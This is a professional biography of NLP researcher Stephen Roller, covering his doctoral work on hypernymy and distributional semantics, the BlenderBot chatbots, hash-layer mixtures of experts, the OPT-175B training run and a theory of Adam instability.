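# Stephen Roller: a professional biography

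## Career outline and doctoral research on word meaning

Stephen Roller is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Roller earned a bachelor's degree at North Carolina State University in 2010 and then a doctorate in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin (2010 to 2017), supervised by Katrin Erk. From 2017 to 2023 Roller worked at FAIR (Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research), a laboratory of Facebook, now Meta. While there, Roller was lead author of the paper on BlenderBot, a chatbot, and joint first author of the paper on OPT-175B, a large language model. Roller then worked at Character.AI and Google DeepMind, and is now at Thinking Machines Lab.

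Other records support parts of this outline. The UTCS Artificial Intelligence page *Stephen Roller* lists Roller among the Austin laboratory's doctoral alumni. The profile *Stephen Roller* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists Character.AI and Thinking Machines Lab as Roller's organizations, without job titles or dates.

Most of Roller's later career concerns neural language models. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a language model is a network that predicts the next word in a text. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. Roller said in a 2020 podcast interview (Software Engineering Daily, *SED 1118 Transcript*) that this number had grown from a few million to billions within a couple of years. Roller also explained why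 training comes in stages. Pretraining, on a very large, general body of text, is so expensive that a laboratory wants to do it only once. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples of some desired behaviour, perhaps a few hundred, and may take only about eight hours on one graphics processor.

### How text can show that a cat is an animal

Roller's doctoral research was about single words and the relations between them. Anyone who reads "The bright girl reads a book" knows that a smart child is looking at pages of text. A program can draw that conclusion only if it has the fact that a girl is a kind of child. Linguists call this "is a kind of" relation hypernymy. For example, *animal* is a hypernym of *cat*, and *cat* is a hyponym of *animal*. WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations, holds many such facts, but databases like it are expensive to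 build and always have gaps. In the dissertation *Identifying Lexical Relationships and Entailments with Distributional Semantics* (2017), Roller studied how much of this knowledge a program can get from plain text.

Distributional semantics represents a word's meaning by the contexts in which the word occurs. In the simplest version, a program counts which words appear near a word such as *cat* in a large collection of text. The counts form a vector, a list of numbers with one place, or dimension, for each context word. Two words with similar vectors probably have related meanings, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. In one of Roller's vector spaces, *brother* and *sister* have a cosine of 0.85, and *brother* and *truck* only 0.14. But the opposites *hot* and *cold* have a cosine of 0.89. A high cosine suggests that two words are related but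 doesn't show how. Cosine is also symmetric, so it cannot distinguish "a cat is an animal" from "an animal is a cat".

Here is a toy case with invented counts. Suppose *cat* occurs 8 times near *furry*, 6 times near *pet* and never near *rights*, while *animal* has counts of 6, 5 and 9 for the same three words. The cosine is 0.65 whichever word comes first. But *animal* occurs in *cat*'s contexts and also in one where *cat* does not, since people write about animal rights and hardly ever about cat rights. The Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis generalizes this: the contexts of a narrow word should be a subset of the contexts of a broader one. Alessandro Lenci and Giulia Benotto turned the idea into a score called invCL. For a narrow word $u$ and a broad word $v$,

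$$CL(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i \min(u_i,v_i)}{\sum_i u_i},\qquad invCL(u,v)=\sqrt{CL(u,v)\,(1-CL(v,u))}.$$

The first factor measures how fully $v$ covers the contexts of $u$, and the second measures how much of $v$ lies outside $u$. For the toy counts, invCL is 0.59 with *cat* as the narrow word and 0.34 with the two words reversed, whereas cosine is the same in both directions.

An older and much more direct method relies on Marti Hearst's 1992 observation that certain phrases indicate hypernymy. If a text contains "animals such as cats", a program can record the pair (*cat*, *animal*) without using vectors. Such phrases, now called Hearst patterns, are precise, but many true pairs never appear in one.

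### What a classifier picks up from word vectors

The inclusion idea works on three context words, but it did badly on real text when Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014) tested it in *Inclusive yet Selective*. They used BLESS, a test set of about 14,000 noun pairs built around 200 concrete nouns. Each pair is a hypernym pair, a part and its whole, a random pair, or a pair of co-hyponyms (*dog* and *cat*, which share a hypernym). A good measure should rank a noun's hypernyms first, and average precision scores the ranking from 0 to 1. With vectors built from counts of the two words on either side, invCL scored .18 for hypernyms and .60 for co-hyponyms, so it was mostly finding co-hyponyms. With the vectors on which Lenci and Benotto had reported success, the two scores were about level (.36 for hypernyms and .38 for co-hyponyms).

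Roller and colleagues therefore let a program learn from labelled examples which dimensions to trust. They scaled each vector to length 1, subtracted one from the other, and kept both the differences and their squares:

$$f_i=\frac{u_i}{\lVert u\rVert}-\frac{v_i}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad g_i=f_i^2.$$

A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, then classified the word pairs. Roller later named this model Asym. It assigned pairs in BLESS to the four relations with an accuracy of .84, compared with .46 for always guessing the most common relation. On LEDS, a set of 2,770 pairs, half of them true hypernym pairs, it reached .85.

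Those scores come from a strict test, in which no word in the test pairs had appeared in training. An earlier model called Concat, by Marco Baroni and colleagues, joins the two vectors end to end and feeds them to a classifier. On BLESS, it scored .98 when words could recur between training and test, and .76 when they could not. Asym's score fell from .90 to .84. Much of Concat's success came from what Roller calls lexical memorization. A classifier that has learned that *animal* is usually a right answer will also accept that a cactus is an animal. Julie Weeds and colleagues reported the same problem at the same time. Vered Shwartz and colleagues disagreed with the remedy, arguing that letting words recur is more realistic because lexicographers mostly add words to an existing dictionary. Roller answered that the aim was to find out what information the vectors hold, and the strict test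 does seem right for that purpose.

In the 2014 paper, the researchers also returned to the inclusion hypothesis. They ran invCL on only the 500 context words that mattered most to Asym. Its score for hypernyms rose from .18 to .58, while using 500 random context words changed almost nothing. They concluded that the hypothesis holds, but only on relevant dimensions. The result is weaker support for the hypothesis than it may seem, because many of the useful context words were about the subject matter of BLESS (*fauna*, *species*, *mechanical*), and the researchers doubted that they would indicate hypernymy in general.

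In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues raised a more basic objection to classifiers of this kind. A linear classifier like logistic regression learns one weight vector, and when the input is a candidate hypernym $H$ laid end to end with a word $w$, that weight vector splits into two halves, $\hat H$ and $\hat w$. The score is then

$$\hat H^\top H+\hat w^\top w.$$

Nothing in it compares $H$ with $w$, so the classifier can detect whether *animal* looks like a typical hypernym, but not whether it is a hypernym of *sofa*. Concat does not avoid this problem at all, while Asym partly avoids it because squaring the difference between two numbers produces a term that multiplies them together.

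Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, accepted the algebra but asked why Concat was still such a strong baseline. They trained it on four data sets and looked up which words in the vocabulary lay closest to $\hat H$. Very few were training words, which should have filled the list if Concat had only memorized them. Then they looked up the closest *contexts*. This is possible because the usual way of compressing a table of counts $M$ splits it into two smaller tables, $M\approx WC^\top$, with words in $W$ and contexts in $C$, and entries in one can be compared with entries in the other. For BLESS, the six closest contexts all had the form "such as" plus a noun, with the nouns *submarine*, *ship*, *seal*, *plane*, *rack* and *rope*. The classifier had been given only vectors and yes-or-no labels, not patterns, yet it had learned that a word often followed by "such as submarines"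 is probably a hypernym of something.

The finding is a nice one, but the paper describes its limits. A real Hearst pattern links two particular words in one sentence, whereas the classifier uses only how one word tends to be used across a whole collection of text. The effect also relied on a grammatical parser that treats "such as" as a single link, and it was much weaker on two of the four data sets.

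The next step was to use the effect on purpose. After training Concat, Roller and Erk removed the direction it had learned, $\hat p$, from every word vector $x$ and trained again on what was left. For a $\hat p$ of length 1 the removal is

$$x-(x^\top\hat p)\,\hat p.$$

On BLESS, the second round found "including" patterns ("animals including snails"), and by the fourth round no recognizable patterns remained. Each round supplied four numbers to a final, nonlinear classifier: the similarity of $H$ and $w$, the strength of the learned direction in each, and the difference between the two strengths. The scores below are F1, which balances the share of "yes" answers that are correct against the share of true pairs found. Medical and TM14 contain looser kinds of implication as well as hypernymy, and Ksim is the model that Levy and colleagues proposed.

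| Model | LEDS | BLESS | Medical | TM14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat | .794 | .612 | .218 | .693 |
| Asym | .865 | .510 | .210 | .671 |
| Ksim | .893 | .488 | .224 | .707 |
| Roller and Erk's model | .901 | .631 | .260 | .697 |

The new model clearly beats Ksim on BLESS and Medical, and the two perform about equally on LEDS and TM14. A linear classifier given the features of both Concat and Asym also scores .631 on BLESS, so the repeated rounds may not have been necessary there. Asym falls behind Concat on BLESS, the reverse of the 2014 result, but the tests differ because this one requires yes-or-no answers and uses different vectors.

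### Back to the patterns themselves

Since the best information in the vectors seemed to reflect Hearst patterns, Roller tried using the patterns themselves soon after joining FAIR. In *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018) searched Wikipedia and the Gigaword news collection for ten patterns, including "Y such as X", "X and other Y" and "Y including X". They kept only pairs that at least two different patterns had produced, which left about 431,000 distinct pairs.

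The simplest score for a pair is its share of all extractions, $p(x,y)=w(x,y)/W$, where $w(x,y)$ is how often the patterns produced the pair and $W$ is the total. This favours common words: (*France*, *country*) beats (*France*, *republic*) partly because *country* is the commoner word. A second score, called ppmi, corrects for that by comparing the pair's frequency with what chance would give. If $x$ is the hyponym in a share $p^-(x)$ of all extractions and $y$ the hypernym in a share $p^+(y)$, chance alone would produce the pair at a rate of $e=p^-(x)\,p^+(y)$. The score is

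$$\log p(x,y)-\log e,$$

or zero where that difference is negative. Neither score helps with a pair that never turned up. For that, the researchers put all the ppmi values in one large table and compressed it with singular value decomposition, a method that keeps only the strongest regularities:

$$spmi(x,y)=\mathbf u_x^\top\,\Sigma_r\,\mathbf v_y.$$

Here $\mathbf u_x$ and $\mathbf v_y$ are short vectors for the two words, and $\Sigma_r$ holds the $r$ largest weights. Words that appear in the patterns in similar ways get similar vectors, so evidence about common animal names can also be used for a rare one.

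On BLESS, the compressed score reached an average precision of .76, against .19 for the best distributional measure. In choosing the broader of two words, it was right 96 percent of the time, against 75 percent. It beat every distributional measure on eight of the nine tests. The exception was LEDS, where it scored .84 against .89 for invCL. The wrong pairs in LEDS are random, so similarity alone is enough to rule out many of them.

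Much of this performance came from the compression. Raw pattern counts scored .49 on BLESS and were right only 46 percent of the time in the direction test. Roller and colleagues write that at least one of the uncompressed scores beat all the distributional measures on seven of nine data sets, but their published figures support only five. The pattern-based and distributional methods also used partly different text. Running the distributional measures on the patterns' text generally made them worse, so the choice of text probably does not explain the gap.

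### The dissertation and the Austin collaborators

The dissertation predates the FAIR paper and reaches a more favorable conclusion about vectors. Roller wrote that distributional semantics "can contribute significantly to difficult lexical and textual entailment tasks". Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence was a trial on SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs, using a system that reasons by formal logic and needs word knowledge from outside. The system judged 73.5 percent of the test pairs correctly with no word knowledge, 81.5 percent with only WordNet, a hand-built database, and 82.7 percent with a set of existing features that included WordNet. Roller's additions, including Asym, raised this to 84.4 percent, a real but small gain. Perfect word knowledge would have given 96.8 percent. The 2016 model was the best at judging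 word pairs, but it did slightly worse than Asym in the full system.

The logic system came out of joint work with Raymond Mooney, who also sat on the dissertation committee. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in the field, lists other collaborations from Roller's time in Austin. With Jason Baldridge and others, Roller wrote a 2012 paper on working out a text's geographical location from its wording. Several papers with Sabine Schulte im Walde from 2013 and 2014 cover German noun compounds and models that combine text with visual and cognitive data. In the dissertation, Roller thanks Mooney, Baldridge, Schulte im Walde and Gemma Boleda as mentors.

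Roller, who had since moved to chatbots, said in the 2020 interview with Software Engineering Daily that the earlier work had been more linguistic, closer to asking "what can computers teach us about language" than to asking how to make computers understand it.

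## Dialogue research at FAIR and the first BlenderBot

Roller came to FAIR from the study of word meaning and had no project waiting. Roller told Software Engineering Daily about looking around for people to work with, giving dialogue "a shot", and liking its mix of new research and hard software engineering. The group included Jason Weston, Y-Lan Boureau, Emily Dinan and Kurt Shuster. They worked on open-domain chatbots, which are meant to converse on any topic and, unlike digital assistants, have no task to complete, such as reporting the weather. Roller's examples of topics were a favourite chess move and the fall of the Roman Empire.

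The group shared software called ParlAI, which Alexander Miller, Weston and others had described in a 2017 paper. It kept testing tools, trained models and dialogue datasets (more than 100 by August 2020) in one place. ParlAI treats anything that produces or receives text as an "agent", including datasets, neural networks and people. Researchers could therefore record a conversation between two people, train a model on it, and replace one of them with the model, with little new code. ParlAI also connected to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and these crowdworkers supplied many of the group's conversations and ratings. An undated copy of ParlAI's documentation names Roller as tech lead, a post that Shuster later held. Meta archived the code on 3 November 2023, and it is now read-only, according to the notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page.

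### Three earlier projects

A language model that relies only on its parameters often makes up facts. Dinan, Roller, Shuster, Weston and two colleagues tried to reduce this with Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations grounded in retrieved text. Two crowdworkers discussed a topic such as armadillos or ice cream, one as a curious learner and the other as an expert with a search engine that looked up Wikipedia passages related to the last few messages. The expert marked a useful sentence and then wrote a reply. Because the dataset includes both the reply and the text used to write it, a model can learn to take the expert's place. Roller described the resulting system as two models, one that finds relevant text and one that writes a reply from it. The researchers collected about 22,000 conversations, and people rated generative versions that used retrieved text 26 percent more engaging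 on average than versions without it. Both figures come from *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020), a position paper that also reviews the group's earlier work.

Dull repetition was another common fault. Standard training takes a conversation $x$ and the reply $y$ that a person actually gave, and splits the reply into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then minimizes

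$$L_{\text{MLE}}=-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which raises the probability of each token the person used, given the tokens before it. This does nothing specific about phrases that the model overuses when it writes replies of its own. Unlikelihood training, which Roller developed with Sean Welleck, Ilia Kulikov, Dinan, Kyunghyun Cho and Weston, adds a second loss. At each step $t$ it takes a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens and penalizes the model for giving them a high probability:

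$$L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_t\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr).$$

The penalty is about 0.11 if the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.1, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.9. Training minimizes $L_{\text{MLE}}+\alpha L_{\text{UL}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers can choose any tokens to penalize, and for BlenderBot they chose tokens from phrases that the model produced more often than people do.

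The third project was about evaluating chatbots. Researchers often had people chat with a bot for a few minutes and rate it from 1 to 5. But raters differ in how strict they are, and the first bot a person tries affects how they score the next. The pool of raters also changes with time. Roller's example was that people working on a Tuesday night may give systematically different ratings from those working on a Saturday morning. Researchers therefore can't safely compare new scores with old ones and have to retest the older bots every time.

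ACUTE-Eval, by Margaret Li, Weston and Roller, replaces the ratings with a choice. An evaluator sees two complete conversations side by side and answers one question about the speakers, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" for engagingness or "Which speaker sounds more human?" for humanness. A strict rater and a generous one can still agree on which speaker is better. Researchers can also reuse old conversations, and can compare their bot with one they cannot run, as long as they have its logs. However, the test needs people both to hold the conversations and to judge them. To avoid the first step, the group often had a model talk to itself and showed evaluators the result. Roller said that this "self-chat" was about ten times cheaper and agreed well with the full test, though according to the position paper it agreed for most systems, not all.

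### How the researchers built BlenderBot

FAIR combined these projects in the first BlenderBot, released in April 2020. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) described models with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. Roller wrote the paper with eleven colleagues, including Shuster, Boureau and Weston. The conference version, which has the same title, revised some of the results (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2021).

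Pretraining used 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit. The model learned to predict each comment from the thread leading up to it. Nine rules removed unsuitable material, such as comments by known bots or with web links. None targeted offensive language, although one dropped comments marked as removed or deleted.

Reddit threads are group discussions, and the researchers wanted a good partner for a conversation between two people. So they fine-tuned the models on four smaller datasets that crowdworkers had written:

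- ConvAI2 (140,000 messages), in which each person plays a character from a short description and gets to know the other;
- Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other responds with sympathy;
- Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000);
- Blended Skill Talk (76,000), which mixes the three skills. One of the two writers could use suggestions from three bots, each trained on one of the other datasets.

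In self-chat, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model to the version with pretraining only, by 60 percent to 40.

A trained model gives only probabilities for the next token, so a separate procedure has to turn them into a reply. BlenderBot used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best ten. Beam search tends to produce short, dull replies, so the researchers blocked the token that ends a reply until the reply had reached a minimum length. A minimum of 5 tokens made almost no difference. With a minimum of 20, evaluators preferred the constrained model by 83 percent to 17, and 40 did about as well (82 to 18). A more complicated method, which predicted a suitable length for each reply, won by 81 to 19. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, slightly longer than the 18.0 that people wrote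 to each other. People talking to the bot also wrote more, 16.3 tokens per message instead of 11.3.

The minimum reply length also changed which design looked best. In early self-chats, a model that only picks replies from its training data beat the 90-million-parameter generator by 67 percent to 33. In conversations with people, the generator won by 71 percent to 29 once it had a minimum length. The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which the generator reworked a retrieved reply. Evaluators clearly preferred the hybrid when neither system had a minimum length, but its advantage disappeared with the minimum.

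### Comparisons with Meena and with people

The main rival was Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot that Google had described earlier in 2020. Google had not released it, so the FAIR researchers used about 100 published Meena conversations. They collected 100 new conversations for each of their own models, each beginning with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured the FAIR model in the 2021 version. The human conversations in the last column came from Google employees.

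| FAIR model | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, pretraining only | 50 | 54 | 44 |
| 2.7B, no minimum length | 50 | 46 | 21 |
| 90M | 61 | 59 | 42 |
| 2.7B | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| 9.4B | 67 | 66 | 45 |
| 2.7B with unlikelihood training | 64 | 70 | 48 |
| 2.7B with Wikipedia retrieval | 61 | 59 | 47 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter model clearly beat Meena on both questions. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, since Google had removed some toxic conversations from the logs, and the employees who talked to Meena knew which bot it was.

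Press coverage and Facebook AI's own announcement, *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), gave a humanness score of 67 percent. Both versions of the paper give 65 percent for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 66 percent for the largest. VentureBeat attributed the 67 to the largest model, so its figure is only one point higher than the paper's. The largest model scored 67 percent on engagingness, so someone may have copied the wrong number, but that is a guess. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

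The more important change between the paper's two versions reduced the measured benefit of fine-tuning in comparisons with people from 13 percentage points to 5. In the 2020 version, the pretraining-only model won 36 percent of these comparisons, a figure Facebook AI used to show how much fine-tuning helped. In the 2021 version that figure was 44 percent, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 49. The benefit was still large in comparisons with Meena, where the fine-tuned model won 75 percent and the pretraining-only model won 50.

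The two additions from the earlier projects, unlikelihood training and Wikipedia retrieval, had mixed results. In 100 conversations, the ordinary model used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. Unlikelihood training cut this to 60. It also produced the best humanness score in the table, but engagingness against Meena fell from 75 to 64. The researchers suspected that the repetition goes unnoticed when short conversations are judged separately. Wikipedia retrieval fixed some errors. When the researchers named an AI researcher and an electronic musician, the ordinary model invented an Italian footballer and an American singer, while the version with retrieval got the facts right. Its ratings still fell. Small talk rarely needs such facts, and the model sometimes used them where they didn't belong.

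### How close to human, and how much scale?

On the day of the release, Kahn (2020), in *Facebook creates the most 'human' chatbot yet*, reported the 49 percent result and quoted Roller: "This indicates that we are pretty close to human-level performance." Roller and his co-authors were much more cautious in the paper, writing that they were "nowhere near as close to solving the problem of open-domain conversation" as the test would suggest. The two statements are compatible if Roller meant only that test, and Facebook AI's announcement did limit its similar claim to "this type of evaluation". A newspaper reader could easily take Roller's sentence more broadly, though the article also listed the bot's main weaknesses.

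The test is weak evidence that the larger model is nearly human, because it could not reliably distinguish even the 90-million-parameter model from people. That model scored 42 percent against people, a loss that was not statistically significant either. The result also depended on which people the model was compared with. The Google employees were livelier company than the crowdworkers, so the 2.7-billion-parameter model did better against conversations between crowdworkers, winning by 56 percent to 44, though this difference was also not significant.

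The researchers also explained why the test missed many faults. Conversations that start with "Hi!" and last 14 turns seldom go deep. The models could take in only 128 tokens of the conversation so far. They contradicted themselves, asked about pets after a user had mentioned a dog, and tended to claim the same pets and favourite bands as the user. When one researcher tried a pun on hay and Harvard, the bot could describe horses and say where Harvard is, but it never connected the two. Roller and colleagues also tested conversations of 28 turns and found no significant drop in the second half, so either the faults take even longer to appear or judges have to read the whole conversation. FAIR's next version, BlenderBot 2.0, added long-term memory and internet search in July 2021. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* page lists Roller among the contributors and includes a warning that the developers had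 not fixed all the bot's safety problems.

Roller and colleagues also argued that a chatbot's quality depends greatly on its fine-tuning data and its method of producing replies, as well as on model size. Their results support this. The 90-million-parameter model beat Meena, which was almost thirty times its size. The 9.4-billion-parameter model predicted text better than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, but evaluators who compared the two directly preferred the smaller by 56 percent to 44, a result the researchers had no explanation for.

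In the podcast interview in August, four months after the paper came out, Roller predicted that somebody would train a network with a trillion parameters "in the next couple years". Roller said that larger networks were learning faster and showing abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that the best plan for a fixed budget was to train the largest possible model for a shorter time. This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because Roller was mostly discussing how efficiently networks learn, while the BlenderBot result was about which chatbot people like. But Roller did not mention the paper's finding that better prediction does not guarantee a better conversation.

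### The safety test

A model trained to imitate people will also imitate their insults. To see how often, the researchers tested the 90-million-parameter model before and after fine-tuning. They gave it the openings of real conversations and checked its replies with a list of unsafe words and a safety classifier, a separate model that flags offensive messages. Dinan and others had trained the classifier partly on messages that people wrote to fool earlier versions. The researchers ran the same checks on the replies that people had actually given. The table shows the percentage of replies flagged.

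| Source of replies | Reddit openings: word list | Reddit openings: classifier | ConvAI2 openings: word list | ConvAI2 openings: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9 | 18.5 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| Model before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 17.8 | 0.10 | 12.1 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

With Reddit openings, fine-tuning cut the share of the model's replies that the classifier flagged from 17.8 percent to 9.5 percent, about half the human rate. The paper attributed the drop to the fine-tuning data, whose writers had been told not to use toxic language. The effect of pretraining was clearer with the friendly ConvAI2 openings, where the classifier flagged the pretrained model's replies three times as often as people's. The model had therefore carried some of Reddit's language into friendly conversation. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged its replies less often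 than people's.

Still, the classifier flagged nearly one reply in ten to the Reddit openings, and hardly any of those replies contained a word on the list. Roller and colleagues cited this as a reason that banning words is not enough, because a sentence can be offensive even if every word in it is harmless. They also argued that training on filtered data would not solve the problem. Generative models tend to copy the conversation they are in, so a user who writes something offensive can still provoke an offensive reply. A safety classifier can check each reply before the user sees it, but it can miss offensive ones.

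The same objection applies to the test, since it relied on an imperfect classifier to count unsafe replies. The test also covered only the smallest model, and the researchers published no such figures for the two larger ones they released. The program they supplied for chatting with BlenderBot did include safety filtering, according to VentureBeat. In the podcast, Roller described a safety model as an extra "backstop" behind the model that writes the replies.

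### What the position paper asks of a chatbot

In June 2020, two months after the release, Roller, Boureau and Weston were equal first contributors to a position paper on where the research should go. Their long-term goal was a "superhuman" chatbot, meaning one that people would on average rather talk to than another person. They did not want it to pass for human. It would have to provide engaging content, behave well and keep learning.

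Engaging content covers much of what BlenderBot lacked, including consistency and a memory that lasts beyond a few turns. Good behaviour means avoiding offence, responding with empathy and protecting privacy, which the authors put ahead of openness and speed wherever these conflict. Avoiding offence is hard partly because what offends depends on the context and the listener. One idea was to use a toxicity classifier as a reward in training, so that the model learns to steer whole conversations away from offensive content. The authors saw a risk that such a model would learn to talk only about the weather.

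Continual learning was the most ambitious request. A fixed dataset goes out of date, so the authors proposed releasing chatbots to the public, collecting the conversations and fine-tuning on them. This requires some sign of which conversations went well, but an unhappy message may be about the user's day rather than the bot. The length and frequency of chats are easy to count, but the authors thought that these measure "the ability to create a sticky habit" rather than quality. They advised against "engagement hacks" but also suggested that released chatbots should focus at first on keeping users coming back, to ensure enough people for experiments. These two pieces of advice are in tension, because a developer who puts retention first has a reason to use such hacks.

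The group had already dealt with the public through an online game in which players wrote replies and voted on them alongside a model's. The game attracted a steady stream of trolls. Many assumed that the bot was learning from them immediately, as Microsoft's Tay had in 2016 when users taught it to make racist remarks, and they suggested highly offensive answers to innocent questions. Others asked sensitive questions, hoping to publicize a bad reply. Roller and colleagues concluded that learning from live users requires "extreme caution and safeguards". Meta returned to this problem with BlenderBot 3.

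## Large language models at Meta: OPT-175B and BlenderBot 3

An ordinary neural network uses every parameter to process every token, so a bigger network is slower. Roller, who in 2020 had expected networks to reach a trillion parameters soon, next worked on adding parameters without adding much computation. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) used a design called a mixture of experts, in which one layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token goes through only one of them.

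The difficulty is choosing the expert. Google's Switch Transformer trains a small router to do it, but the router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts unless the training loss includes an extra term to prevent this. Roller and colleagues dropped the router. Before training, they assigned every token in the vocabulary to an expert and stored the assignments in a table, known as a hash. If the table sends *cat* to expert 17, it does so in every sentence. The output for the token $x_t$ is

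$$\mathbf h_t=\text{FFN}_{\text{hash}(x_t)}(\bar{\mathbf h}_t),$$

where FFN is the chosen expert and $\bar{\mathbf h}_t$ is the network's internal representation of the token in its context. The rest of the sentence therefore still affects what the expert computes, but not which expert computes it.

The researchers compared the models on Reddit text by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 23 is like choosing among 23 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Every model in the table except the last uses about the same computation per token.

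| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 222 million | 24.90 |
| Switch, 64 experts | 751 million | 23.65 |
| Hash, 64 experts | 751 million | 23.16 |
| Switch, 128 experts | 1.28 billion | 23.52 |
| Hash, 128 experts | 1.28 billion | 22.89 |
| Deeper ordinary network | 755 million | 22.72 |

The fixed table beat Switch's trained router, although a deeper ordinary network did better than both at the expense of speed. With 4.5 billion parameters, the hash model also beat BASE, another method that learns its assignments, and trained about 11 percent faster. Switch was slightly ahead in two other tests, one with five layers of 16 experts and one with a very large vocabulary.

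Giving similar words to the same expert worked worse than assigning words at random (23.90 against 23.22). The researchers thought this was because similar words need the finest distinctions, which are easier to make in separate experts. They also concluded that the existing routers were probably not very good, since a rule that learns nothing did this well. They recommended hashing for very large models partly because researchers can usually train such a model only once, and a hash has little to tune. Roller's next large project was a training run of that kind, though with an ordinary network.

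### An open counterpart to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, came out in 2020. Outsiders could pay to send it text but could not examine the model itself. In *OPT* (2022), Susan Zhang, Roller, Naman Goyal and sixteen colleagues set out to build a rough equivalent that researchers could study. Zhang, Roller and Goyal were equal first authors. The team trained models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens of books, news, web pages and Reddit threads, and kept most of GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of a failed run. The largest, OPT-175B, performed about as well as GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks.

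The paper lists who did what under twelve headings. Zhang alone did the initial planning, and Goyal, who had also worked on the first BlenderBot, helped make training efficient. Roller is listed under eight headings, more than anyone else. These include training infrastructure, data preparation, evaluation and writing, and Roller is the only person listed for the dialogue tests. Roller was also one of ten people who trained and monitored OPT-175B. Meta published a logbook kept by the on-call engineers, which is 114 pages long according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*.

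### Two months of restarts

The run used 992 Nvidia A100 graphics processors and lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Each time, the engineers paused the run, looked for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They estimated that the job had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Lockwood calculates that the cluster did useful work for 52 to 59 percent of the period. The real share may be higher, since the calculation assumes that the processors always ran at their top reported speed.

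The other problem was that the loss, a measure of prediction error that should fall during training, sometimes shot up. The team's main remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. They noticed that two internal measurements tended to behave abnormally when the loss shot up, and used these to pick a checkpoint from before the trouble. Early on, they also tightened the limit on the size of updates. At one point they replaced the training algorithm, Adam, with a simpler one, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Testing each change separately would have cost far too much, so nobody knows exactly which were necessary.

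Zhang and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions of OPT-175B at 75 tons, about one seventh of the 500 tons estimated for GPT-3, and attributed the difference to newer hardware and more efficient code. The 75 tons exclude trial runs, smaller models and downtime, which would roughly double the total. There is also no standard way to count these emissions, so the one-seventh figure is best read as a rough comparison of the two final training runs.

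### Why the loss can explode

A year later, Zhang, Roller and Goyal were among seventeen authors of a possible explanation for such failures. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, blamed Adam, the standard algorithm for training large language models. At each step, training computes a gradient for every parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of recent gradients and another, $v_t$, of their squares. It then updates the parameter $\theta$ by

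$$u_t=\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t u_t.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ in these runs, that prevents division by zero. Normally $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter, but if a parameter's gradient has stayed at $10^{-10}$ for a long time, $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator, $u_t$ is about 0.01, and the parameter hardly moves. If one batch of text then produces a gradient of $10^{-7}$, $u_t$ jumps to about 0.31, roughly thirty times as large.

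Molybog and colleagues think this happens to whole layers at once, usually near the input. These layers learn useful features early, their gradients shrink below $\varepsilon$, and they nearly stop changing. Because each batch is huge, their gradients also barely vary from step to step. But the later layers keep changing, and eventually an unusual batch requires different features from the early layers. The early layers' gradients then rise above $\varepsilon$, and all the parameters in the layer move by similar distances, some up and some down. In a model with billions of parameters, such a step is almost unrelated to the direction that would lower the loss. The loss rises, which makes the next gradients larger still and starts a chain reaction. It ends when the gradients vary enough from step to step for normal updates to resume.

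The evidence comes from four models. The two smallest, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, had no loss spikes and no layers in the suspicious state. The 65-billion-parameter model had moderate trouble and the 546-billion-parameter model had a lot. In the largest, the gradients of the early layers rose one step before the loss did. The theory also explains why Google's engineers could avoid a spike by skipping the batches around it, even though the same batches did no harm later.

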